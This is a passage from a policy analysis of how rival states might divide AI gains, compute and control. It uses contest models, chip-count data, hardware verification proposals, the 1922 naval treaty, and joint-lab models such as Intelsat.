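| Equal | 130 | 70 | 35% | 5% |
| Everything to B | 80 | 120 | 60% | 13% |

Even if A handed B the whole gain from AI and became the poorer of the two, B would have a smaller share of military strength than it started with. B could try to make up the difference by spending a larger fraction of its output on its forces. Under the equal split, if A spent 3% of its output on its forces, B would have to spend about 14% to get back to a 20% share of strength, and A could easily respond by spending a little more.

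The factor of ten is only an assumption. With an equal split, B keeps its 20% share of strength if AI makes A's spending about 2.15 times as effective. B ends up relatively stronger than it was before AI if the true factor is lower, and relatively weaker if it is higher. Neither government could know the factor until the systems had been used in a war.

If Fearon is right about nuclear retaliation, a nuclear-armed B might be quite safe from invasion even with 5% of the strength, so the last column of the table matters most to countries without nuclear protection.

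### When it matters who gains more

Political scientists have long argued about whether states mind a partner gaining more from a deal than they do. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, describes the two camps. Neoliberal institutionalists are optimistic about cooperation and assume that states care mainly about absolute gains, meaning how much better off a deal makes them. Structural realists expect more conflict and assume that states care largely about relative gains, meaning how much better they do than others. Joseph Grieco made the realist case in 1988 in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*.

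If two states cared only about relative gains, they could never agree on a deal, because whatever improved one state's relative position would worsen the other's. Most real cases are less extreme. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two actors, but matter much less if the situation isn't already a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal.

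Snidal also finds that the effect is weaker with more than two competitors, partly because a state that turns down a profitable deal with one rival may fall behind all the others. This gives some hope for AI agreements among many countries. But if only the United States and China have a realistic chance of leading, their situation is close to the two-actor case, where the problem is worst.

Powell answers that a state's concern about relative gains depends on the constraints it faces, so that concern can change even if the state's basic aims don't. One constraint is the cost of fighting. Suppose A and B also dispute an island worth 1, each state's chance of winning a war over it equals its share of military strength, and the AI deal raises B's share from 20% to 35%. If fighting costs each side 0.1, the deal raises the value of war to B from 0.1 to 0.25, and A has to offer B more of the island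 to keep the peace. If fighting costs each side 0.4, war is worth less than nothing to B before and after the deal, so A can let B grow richer without conceding any of the island.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) discusses a 1994 article by Powell, published after his *Absolute and Relative Gains*. According to that discussion, a state's concern about relative gains results from its security environment, including whether attacking is easier than defending, so scholars have to explain that concern rather than assume it. The essay also argues that dividing any fixed good produces only relative gains. For example, when China and India reaffirmed their existing border in 1993, India accepted less land than it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed.

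AI can make both states richer than they were, so AI income isn't fixed in that way. But once AI has added 100 units of income, each unit that goes to B is unavailable to A, so the states can both gain from AI and still quarrel over how to divide the gains.

They might also disagree about what counts as gaining equally. Under the equal split, A and B each gain 50 and A's lead in output stays at 60, but B's share of the total rises by 15 percentage points. If they divide the gain in proportion to earlier output, the shares stay at 80% and 20%, but A's lead doubles to 120. A has more reason to object to the equal split if the ratio of forces decides wars, while B has more reason to object to the proportional split if an invader needs a certain surplus of troops and weapons over the defender.

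The usual case for ignoring relative gains is that two states that deal with each other repeatedly can both do well by cooperating, even if each would gain by cheating once. The 2024 essay points out that this argument fails if one side can eliminate the other, because there may then be no future dealings. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) therefore has good reason to care about relative gains, even if it ignores them in ordinary trade.

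### From income to armed force

A government has to receive income before it can spend it on weapons, so it matters who gets the payment. Suppose B's government collects 30% of national output, which gave it 6 a year before AI. If B's half of the AI gain goes to private companies and households, the government's revenue rises to 21. If A pays the 50 directly to B's government, the revenue rises to 56. A's government, taxing A's 130 at the same rate, collects 39. If both governments spent the same fraction of their revenue on defence, B would have the larger military budget, although its economy is only about half the size of A's.

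A could avoid this by paying B's citizens directly. B's government could still raise their taxes, but it would have to take the money from people who already thought of it as theirs.

B must then find someone who will sell it weapons, or build its own. Money is of limited use if the most important suppliers refuse to sell, as the United States refuses to sell China its most advanced AI chips. B also needs engineers, officers and technicians who can make the new equipment work.

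The political scientist Michael Beckley argues, according to the Wilson Quarterly (2010), that theories of military power based on material resources miss economic development, which includes technology, infrastructure and skilled people. An undeveloped country can spend heavily on its armed forces and still be no match for a rich one. Others had attributed differences in military power to democracy and Western culture, but Beckley found that neither explained them once he held GDP per person constant. He treats Vietnam's defeat of the United States, the obvious counterexample, as an exception.

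Beckley later proposed measuring a country's power by multiplying its GDP by its GDP per person. Total GDP measures how much a country produces, while GDP per person roughly indicates how much it has left after feeding, policing and caring for its population. For example, China had a much larger economy than Britain when Britain defeated it in the First Opium War, but it also had many more people to support. Beckley criticises the standard index of national capabilities for counting inputs such as military spending as if they were results, so that a country could raise its score by making enemies and building a huge army to fight them.

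The equal split looks more alarming to A on Beckley's measure. If A and B have equal populations, the measure is proportional to the square of each country's output. Before AI, B's share of power was 400 out of 6,800, or about 6%. After the split it is 4,900 out of 21,800, or about 22%, which is nearly four times as large even though B's share of output less than doubles.

This probably overstates the effect of a payment. GDP per person is a good sign of military effectiveness because rich countries usually have skilled workers and reliable institutions. A payment from abroad would raise B's average income at once, but B would still have the same schools, factories and officers. GDP per person would be a much better guide to B's military effectiveness if B had earned the extra income by using AI throughout its own economy than if it had received a transfer.

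Such measures also leave a lot unexplained. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) cites earlier work showing that complicated indexes of national power usually rank countries in almost the same order as a single figure such as GDP, military spending or energy consumption. It also cites Ivan Arreguín-Toft's study of 196 wars over two centuries, in which the side with more military strength and population won only 71% of the time. Random guessing would pick the winner half the time, so the advantage helps but is far from decisive.

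The 71% figure covers only wars that took place. A much weaker state often gives in without fighting, and when it does fight, it often has some reason for confidence, such as difficult terrain or a willingness to accept more losses. So greater resources probably help a state in bargaining more than its record in wars suggests. The study also measures strength and population, not wealth, so it can't show how much a payment to B would improve B's chances.

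Even if B can eventually turn money into effective forces, it may not do so in time. If B needs five years to train people and build weapons, and A's military AI becomes decisive in two, B's new forces will arrive three years too late. Slow conversion is less of a problem when power shifts gradually. A can then see B's forces growing and reduce its payments, and B has time to react if A stops paying. Payments are therefore most useful when neither side expects a sudden advantage.

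### What could be shared

Dennis and her colleagues, several of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divide international AI benefit-sharing into three types:

- **Resources** for developing AI, including compute, data, technical talent and information about how developers train their models.
- **Access** to finished AI systems, through applications, through an online connection that other software can use, or by publishing the model itself.
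- **Financial proceeds**, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the tax revenue from AI-driven growth.

They designed these categories mainly for sharing with low- and middle-income countries. For rivals, it is more useful to ask how easily the recipient could turn each item into military strength and whether the giver could take it back. A rough ranking, from the hardest to convert to the easiest, might look like this:

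| What A shares | How B could gain military strength from it | Whether A can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Money saved on health care can go to the armed forces | A can stop supplying new doses |
| Monitored model access | Planners can disguise military questions as civilian ones | Yes, almost at once |
| Cash | B can buy weapons and hire engineers, if others will sell | A can stop paying, but can't recover what B has spent |
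| Chips | B can train and run military models | Only if the chips stay in A's data centres |
| Model weights | B can adapt and run a finished model in secret | No |

Medicines can greatly benefit B's people while barely affecting the military balance. They still have some military value, because if B had planned to spend 2 on a drug that A now provides free, it can spend that 2 on artillery instead.

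With monitored access, B sends its questions to a model that stays on A's computers. A can watch for dangerous requests, slow the service down or offer a model a generation or two behind its best. But the controls that make sharing safer for A also reduce the security B gets from it. A may learn a lot from what B asks, and B's companies and hospitals may come to rely on a system that A can switch off during a crisis. In a summary of the GovAI report with the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis warn that leading states could use such dependence to influence the countries that receive AI benefits.

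Clare and colleagues say money gives recipients the most flexibility but may not satisfy countries that want a part in developing AI. Money's place in the ranking depends heavily on what B can buy. B could turn cash into chips within months in an open market, but under strict export controls it might have to spend years building its own chip industry.

Chips are more directly useful than cash because B can use them to train new models, or to adapt or run the ones it already has. Dennis and her colleagues note that cloud access is easier to adjust than hardware, since the provider can increase or withdraw it as needed. They also note that large amounts of compute may be of limited use to a country that lacks the people to exploit them.

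Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training. With them, B could make as many copies of the model as it liked, retrain it to remove A's restrictions and use it without A's knowledge. B would still need chips to run the model, so weights might be worth less than a large shipment of chips to a country with very little compute. For a rival such as China, which has its own data centres, the weights of the best model would probably be the largest transfer of power in the table.

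A better payoff for second place can reduce the pressure to race, but sharing technology may increase it. Dennis and her colleagues cite models in which sharing some AI technologies narrows the gap between leader and follower. A follower that had little hope of winning may then decide the race is worth entering.

Governments seem likely to favour the less powerful options. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that governments restrict sharing tightly because AI has both civilian and military uses. They add that earlier benefit-sharing efforts rarely reduced imbalances of power. In global health, for instance, poorer countries have provided genetic material for research but have usually not received the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products.

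Wiaterek and Snoeij's examples mostly involve countries with little leverage over the states they dealt with. A nuclear-armed rival with its own AI industry could demand more, but it would also be the country the leader was most reluctant to strengthen.

Rivals sometimes share security technology when both benefit. Dennis and her colleagues mention that the United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in space to help them avoid satellite collisions. A crash could scatter debris that endangers everyone's satellites, so the United States protects its own by helping China. Tools for detecting pandemics might work similarly, since they would protect B from a shared danger but not from A.

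### Telling civilian AI from military AI

A could share more technology if it could check that B was using it only for civilian purposes. In their essay for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, where such checks are nearly impossible. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so an inspector would need to examine a system's code, training data and uses to tell them apart. AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector with that much access could learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

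Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because states keep it in fairly few dedicated facilities. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or its other industries. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to model AI inspections on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear sites.

They expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise too. Warships have cabins and life-support systems for their crews, but a cargo ship that steers itself could carry missile launchers and look much like any other cargo ship. With few changes, software for coordinating delivery drones could coordinate attack drones. B might therefore turn the civilian technology that A shares into military technology without A noticing.

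They propose deliberately making military systems recognisable. Their example is long-range missiles and the rockets that launch satellites, which the United States and the Soviet Union deployed in similar ways in the early 1960s. By the 1970s, both countries had put their missiles in underground silos hardened against attack, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. These choices made missiles easier to tell apart from space rockets, though neither government made them for the sake of arms control.

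Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members could put verifiable digital marks in military systems, run them on distinct hardware or require that their decisions come with explanations people can follow. They would audit one another and refuse to supply military AI to countries that didn't adopt the same standards. The proposal is modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and impose stricter conditions on outsiders.

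Companies might accept such rules for commercial reasons. According to Vaynman and Volpe, American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they could have lost $600 million a year if they were shut out of regulated markets. AI companies that want military contracts could face similar pressure.

The comparison with rockets also shows a weakness in the proposal. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but only someone with access to an AI system can check it for a digital mark. B could also hide a military system by leaving the mark off and calling the system civilian. Inspectors would then have to examine civilian systems as well, which would bring back the intrusive inspections the cartel was supposed to avoid. Separate hardware might work better if inspectors could count and locate it without seeing what ran on it.

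Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states will be tempted to cheat, and say a cartel is possible only if a secret lead would be short and of limited value, and if the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could not use it to eliminate its adversaries. They expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time, which would help meet these conditions. The cartel could therefore make sharing safer between rivals who don't expect either side to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Rivals who do expect one would benefit most from reliable checks but would also have the strongest reason to cheat.

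## Whether equal shares of computing power give equal shares of strategic power

Inspectors may never be able to tell military AI from civilian AI, but they can count chips without knowing what anyone runs on them. This makes compute the most natural thing for rivals to divide. They could split the world's AI chips equally, or 60-40, and check the totals every year. But an equal split gives two states an equal chance of prevailing only if they also get the same results from each chip.

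### Counting the chips

AI chips are scarce, and few companies can make them. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in American data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes growing strain on supplies of advanced circuits, memory and packaging, so a state left out of a deal couldn't quickly make its own chips.

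Analysts convert different chips into "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's. By this measure, Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and reports that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

The United States has most of it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. China's share depends on what analysts count:

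| What is counted | China's share |
|---|---|
| Compute that has ended up in the country since 2022 | about 10% |
| Compute owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | just over 5% |
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | 15% |
| AI compute measured by electrical power | about 11% |

The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which was published before Epoch added smuggled chips to its data. The cluster figure is also Epoch AI's. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that such data for China are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. The power figure, from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, may be higher than the ownership figure partly because China's less efficient chips use more electricity for the same work.

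Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, which American rules generally allow.

Washington could also change the ratio by licensing exports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so those exports would more than double the roughly two million China had at the end of 2025.

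Chip counts would be a badly misleading measure of computing power in a treaty. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, about four times as many. But Huawei's expected output has the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Nvidia's has that of 23 million, about 26 times as much.

Even H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as many operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950, but it moves data to and from memory only twice as fast as the better version of that chip. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is producing answers. If B received 6.75 of the better Huawei chips for every B300 that A received, the two sides would have equal arithmetic speed, but B would have over three times A's memory speed. But Nvidia's more mature software gets more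 out of its chips. Negotiators would have to agree on how to measure computing power before they could divide it.

### From a share of chips to a chance of winning

Suppose that A's chance of prevailing over B depends only on how much compute each has. Call these amounts C_A and C_B. Economists often describe such contests with a formula named after Gordon Tullock:

- A's chance = C_A^m / (C_A^m + C_B^m)

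The exponent m determines how much an advantage in compute raises a side's chance of winning. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls a contest "rich-rewarding" when m is above 1, because the richer side's chance of winning is then greater than its share of the resources, and "poor-rewarding" when m is below 1.

| m | A's chance with 60% of the chips | Share of the chips A needs for a 60% chance |
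|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 69% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 55% |
| 4 | 84% | 52.5% |

An even split gives each side a 50% chance whatever m is. This is a good argument for an even split, since the rivals don't have to agree on m. But m still determines how much an error in the split changes those chances. If A turns out to have 55% of the chips instead of 50%, its chance rises to 55% when m is 1 and to 69% when m is 4.

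With an unequal split, m also affects what each side will accept. If A has 60% of the chips and fighting costs each side 0.1 of the stake, war is worth 0.5 to A when m is 1 and about 0.74 when m is 4. Two governments could therefore agree on exactly how many chips each has and still fail to reach a deal because they disagree about m.

Very little is known about m for AI, because no two states have fought a war with highly advanced systems. Research on earlier wars offers only rough guidance, and little of it applies to data centres. In the study of 196 wars described earlier, the stronger side won 71% of the time. That result fits an m of about 1.3 if the stronger side typically had twice the resources, or about 0.6 if it had five times as many. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester argued in 1916 that when every gun can fire at every enemy, a force's strength grows with the square of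 its numbers, which loosely corresponds to an m of 2.

Modellers of AI races have to choose a value for sensitivity to the contest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses the value that makes the model's laboratories devote half their compute to research, though in some versions of the model no value does so. This is a reasonable way to complete a model, but it doesn't measure how strongly compute affects who wins a real contest.

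The exponent probably also differs between contests. It could be high in a race to a breakthrough, where being slightly faster means being first, especially if AI speeds up AI research. It could be close to zero in a war of conquest against a nuclear power, because extra chips would do little to prevent retaliation. Dividing chips therefore affects the rivals' chances in several contests at once, and there may be no ratio that suits all of them.

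### When one side has better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) uses a more general formula in which contestants can differ in efficiency as well as effort. For AI, the simplest version multiplies each side's chips by the efficiency of its algorithms to give "effective compute".

Suppose A and B have equal numbers of chips, but A's algorithms are six months ahead. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, A gets 1.73 times as much from each chip (the square root of 3) and has 63% of the effective compute. If it grows sixfold, A gets 2.45 times as much and has 71%. If A's odds of winning are the ratio of its effective compute to B's, raised to the power m, then its chances of winning are also 63% and 71% when m is 1. When m is 4, they rise to 90% and 97%. To match A's effective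 compute, B would need 63% of the chips in the slower case and 71% in the faster one.

Estimates of the growth rate vary widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found growth of 2.83 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much models improve each year with the same training compute, then calculates how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement. Its central estimate is a sixfold gain, but results for three families of models range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. Across that range, a six-month lead would give A between 50% and 88% of the effective compute.

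*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also questions whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. It argues that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so the measured gain depends on the size of the run and on the older algorithm used for comparison. The compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, which may explain much of the progress that other researchers attribute to the passage of time.

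If so, an equal division of chips would be more stable than the six-month example suggests, because both sides could do runs large enough to benefit from the same improvements. An unequal division would be less fair than the chip shares suggest. For example, if efficiency rose with the square root of compute, a state with 60% of the chips would have about 65% of the effective compute, even if both sides knew the same methods.

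These estimates mostly concern how fast the whole field is improving. B also needs to know how fast a follower can match what the leader has already done, which may be much easier than doing it first. The follower knows that the result is possible, and it can read published work, hire people who know the method or train its own model on the leader's outputs. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers relied on better selection and cleaning of data. But matching a larger model on some tests doesn't show that the smaller one is equal in general.

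If B could copy A's methods within two months, A's share of effective compute would be 57% instead of 71%, assuming sixfold yearly growth. An equal division of chips is therefore more reassuring when a rival can catch up quickly. Secrecy makes it less reassuring, and a state that expects to be judged only on its chips has a strong reason to keep its algorithms secret.

### Thresholds, uses and other inputs

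The Tullock formula depends only on the ratio between the two sides, so its result stays the same if both double their chips. This makes it a poor description of a technology with thresholds. Suppose that designing a decisive cyber weapon takes 10 million units of effective compute, and that A's algorithms get two units from each chip while B's get one. With 4 million chips each, neither side can design the weapon. With 6 million each, only A can. With 10 million each, both can. If a treaty fixed the ratio of chips but let the total grow, there would be a period when only A had the weapon. A limit on the total could keep both sides below the threshold, if they knew where it was.

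Chips are needed to train a model once and then to run it. If A and B have the same number of chips, but A has to use half of them to develop new models while B obtains copies without training them, B can run twice as many copies as A. A limit on the size of training runs would not affect this advantage.

Strategic power also depends on what the copies do. States A and B could each own 10 million chips, with A's generating advertisements and B's searching for flaws in A's military networks. Companies make many of the decisions about how chips are used, and Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers. A government could redirect civilian chips in an emergency, so peacetime use is a weak guide to wartime power. But it would still need models, trained staff and plans for using the chips.

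Chips also need electricity, good data and skilled engineers. If B's power stations could run only 70% of its chips, an equal division of chips would give A 59% of the working compute. B could build more power stations, but replacing experienced researchers or secret military data would probably take longer. The rivals might compensate by giving B more chips, but that would create a new imbalance once B had fixed its shortages.

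Owning chips now also doesn't guarantee a supply of new ones. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. If B received its half of the chips from A's companies, it would depend on them for the next generation, and they could deliver late. With the world total growing by a factor of 3.3 each year, a side that received each new batch three months after its rival would have 43% of the chips at any moment instead of the promised half.

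### Verifying and keeping a ratio

A count of AI chips could begin with chipmakers' sales records, because relatively few companies own most of the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a census of existing chips, followed by a registry and random inspections of data centres, chip factories and the machines that make chips. They expect the census to find nearly all of the chips fairly easily, but think it would be very hard to prove that no secret government data centre existed.

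Outsiders can already estimate the size of large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts. To hide a million H100-equivalents with similar chips, a state would need about twelve such sites and over 2 gigawatts of electricity. It could hide a smaller amount more easily, especially in existing factories.

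Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's analysts had to assume that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the chips diverted to China. Their range for smuggled chips implies that China had between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total. Honest mistakes can also distort counts. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its world total by about a million, or 5%.

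Suppose A and B each declare 10 million chips and B hides another million. B's chance of prevailing rises from 50% to 52% if m is 1, and to 59% if m is 4. The hidden chips would matter far more if strict rules limited how the declared ones could be used. If no declared training run could use more than 100,000 chips, B could use its million hidden chips for a run ten times as large as any A was allowed.

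The chips could help enforce such rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures with a second processor that monitors them. The device could prove to a rival, without revealing the model, that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, or it could block a larger run. The chip's owner might set the rules alone, or a group of states might have to approve them. Early versions could have weaker security and support only simple rules.

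Aarne and Petrie examine several ways to preserve a balance of power with these devices. The simplest, a cap on each state's total compute, would not need them, because good tracking of the supply chain would be enough. The devices would help cap the size of models or training runs. However, algorithms would keep improving under a cap on size, and a state with more chips overall could use them to run AI research assistants that improved its algorithms faster.

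The states could instead cap what their models can do, which would also limit gains from algorithms. They would need tests that a government could not cheat by making its model perform badly on purpose, which Aarne and Petrie consider technically very difficult. Even with such a cap, the state with more chips could run more copies of its model.

Another option is to share the leading models. B could run A's best model privately on its own protected chips, which would prevent B from copying the weights or removing the safeguards. A could not later withdraw the model. This would give B more security than monitored access does and leave A with more control than handing over the weights would. It would work only if both sides trusted the hardware.

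Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could have the power to disable much of the other's compute by refusing to renew the chips' operating licences. They expect a lagging state to use this power mainly as leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. But if hospitals and power grids depended on AI, shutting down a rival's chips could look like an attack. A third party might also hold some of the compute in escrow.

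To create trust in the hardware, each bloc could supply one of two processors whose outputs have to match. Inspectors could also take a random sample of finished devices for detailed testing. Testing one device in a thousand would give them a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a chance of over 99% if there were 5,000. This works well against a state that needs thousands of altered chips. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model, and the sample would have only a 0.1% chance of including it.

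The theft of a model could shift the balance of strategic power even if each side's share of chips stayed the same. If the follower stole the leader's model, the gap between them might narrow for a while, because the leader would lose its advantage in algorithms. If the side with more chips stole the better model, it could also run more copies of it. In either case, the victim would have less reason to keep its promises about chips.

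Besides verification, another obstacle is that guaranteeing a balance of power would be what Aarne and Petrie call "a big ask" of leading states. If the United States and China pooled their 72% and 10% shares of compute and divided them equally, each would have 41%, and the United States would give up over two-fifths of its compute. Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to prefer a narrower promise not to threaten other countries' security, and a lagging state to push for a balance while it still has the military and economic strength to bargain for one. Patell and Guest likewise treat preserving a balance of AI capabilities as an alternative to having the leader promise restraint.

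### The naval ratios of 1922

Rivals have divided a measurable source of military power before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty also limited the size of individual ships and their guns, and stopped most construction of capital ships for ten years.

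Japan's negotiators had wanted 70% of the American tonnage but accepted 60%. The difference mattered because Japanese planners believed an attacking fleet needed to be at least one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70%, and 1.67 times at 60%. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, which would make it harder for their fleets to operate near Japan. The negotiators had limited how the ships could be used as well as their number, and rivals dividing compute could do something similar. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could agree not to build very large fleets of drones, which would make it harder to turn better AI into military power.

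The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign observers could watch. Countries exceeded some limits on individual ships, yet they couldn't secretly build a second fleet. Data centres are also large, but they can be built faster, and what happens inside them is harder to judge from a photograph.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a country could have, so the navies competed by building large numbers of cruisers just below the limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then limited the total size of the American, British and Japanese cruiser fleets. If rivals capped chips, they would probably compete harder over algorithms, but a later treaty could not easily limit those because they are hard to count.

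The capital ship ratio lasted for about fourteen years, partly because warships were slow to build. AI compute has more than tripled every year since 2022, so negotiators would have to keep updating the limits, and at each update a state that had grown stronger could demand more. Many Japanese naval officers had resented their country's lower ratio from the start, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits expired at the end of 1936. China could object just as strongly to limits based on its current share of chips.

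## Joint control of a single AI project

Rivals could build one AI system together and divide the rights over it, instead of dividing chips between two programmes. Two states can jointly own a trained model, much as two families can own a house, even though nobody can split the model into two working halves. They can share out votes, vetoes, income, the right to inspect the work and the power to switch the system off.

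Rivals who share a project can divide votes as finely as income, but they cannot divide control this way. Suppose A and B are the only members and decide by simple majority. A decides everything with 51% of the votes and nothing with 49%. If decisions need a two-thirds majority, every split from 34–66 to 66–34 gives each side a veto. Voting power therefore has a threshold, as the strategic hill does, and on any single question either A decides, B decides, or both must agree.

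The rivals could avoid this by dividing decisions by subject. A might choose the site and B the head of safety, while releasing a model would require both to agree. They could also admit other members. If A and B each have 45% of the votes and other states have 10%, neither can win a vote without outside support, but each must trust the other states not to side permanently with its rival.

### The case for a joint US–China laboratory

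Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the United States and China jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world. They argue as follows:

1. The winner of an AI race may gain unassailable military dominance, and the loser may face annihilation.
2. A state that falls behind may attack before the leader gets that far.
3. Giving up advanced AI would cost too much, because its civilian uses will matter even more than its military ones.
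4. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a leader could bring its rival level at once by sharing.
5. A bare promise to share isn't credible, because either state could secretly keep a better model and hand over a worse one.
6. If both states own the best laboratory, each can be confident that it has the best models.

On this argument, each side gives up only its chance of ruling the world, and in return escapes the risk of being ruled.

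The laboratory would merge two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would channel their AI investments into it. It would train one base model and adapt a version for each country, which would reduce disagreement over what a single shared system should aim at. The two countries would also split the compute for running models roughly equally. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), an earlier essay by the same two writers, suggested one American and one Chinese chief executive, with control and profits shared equally.

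The earlier essay compares the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Two runners at the starting line should call it off, but a runner with a head start of nine and a half miles might reasonably run. Let W be what a state gains by winning and L what it loses by losing, both compared with calling off the race, and let p be its chance of winning. Racing is then worth:

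- pW − (1 − p)L

Calling off the race is better at p = 0.5 whenever L is greater than W, but at p = 0.9 only if L is more than nine times W. The argument is therefore least persuasive to the leader, whose consent the laboratory needs. The United States has far more AI compute than China, so American officials might well put p above a half. Goldstein and Salib accept that a state that is ahead has more reason to race if each addition to its lead is worth more than the last.

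Under step 6, each state could also cheat by taking the shared model and secretly improving it, which is easier than building a better one from scratch. Goldstein and Salib reply that the most powerful systems will need large, conspicuous industrial sites, and that the two countries need transparency only about the best models. This is a good answer to a secret programme that starts from scratch, because if the joint laboratory had 80% of the two countries' compute and the secret programme had 5%, the programme's algorithms would have to be 16 times as efficient to keep up. The reply is weaker against a programme that uses its 5% to make the shared model better at one thing, such as breaking into military networks.

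### CERN and Intelsat

Proposals for international AI projects often take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests Intelsat instead. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites.

According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen types of important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so the United States needed some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement on matters such as budgets and launches fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans could not block such decisions indefinitely.

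Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this arrangement to AI, with nine founding countries led by the United States.

| Model | Who votes | Who hosts | Who receives the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US–China laboratory | The two countries, equally | Undecided | Each gets its own version, half the profits and about half the compute for running models |
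| CERN | One vote for each member state | France and Switzerland | Everyone, through published results |
| Intelsat in 1964 | Members, weighted by their use of the system | An American company managed it, and members could own their ground stations | Members got satellite service, technical data and a return on their investment |
| Intelsat for AGI | Countries, weighted by investment, with 52% for the United States | Half the compute in the United States, half in other founding countries | Investors get profits, and countries outside that follow the rules get limited access and a small share |

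CERN's rules of equal voting and open publication would be hard to apply to a strategic AI project. The United States would be unlikely to accept the same vote as a much smaller country, and publishing a powerful model would make it available to anyone, including terrorists.

Intelsat's rules worked, but among allies. American officials kept the first negotiations small partly because they feared the Soviet Union would delay them, and the Soviets launched a competing system in 1971. Intelsat's members also kept their military satellites separate. The United States later accepted less control under a new agreement that capped its votes at 40% from 1973. But it had expected its technological lead to fade, and had promised to renegotiate in return for control in the early years. A state that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to make or keep such a promise.

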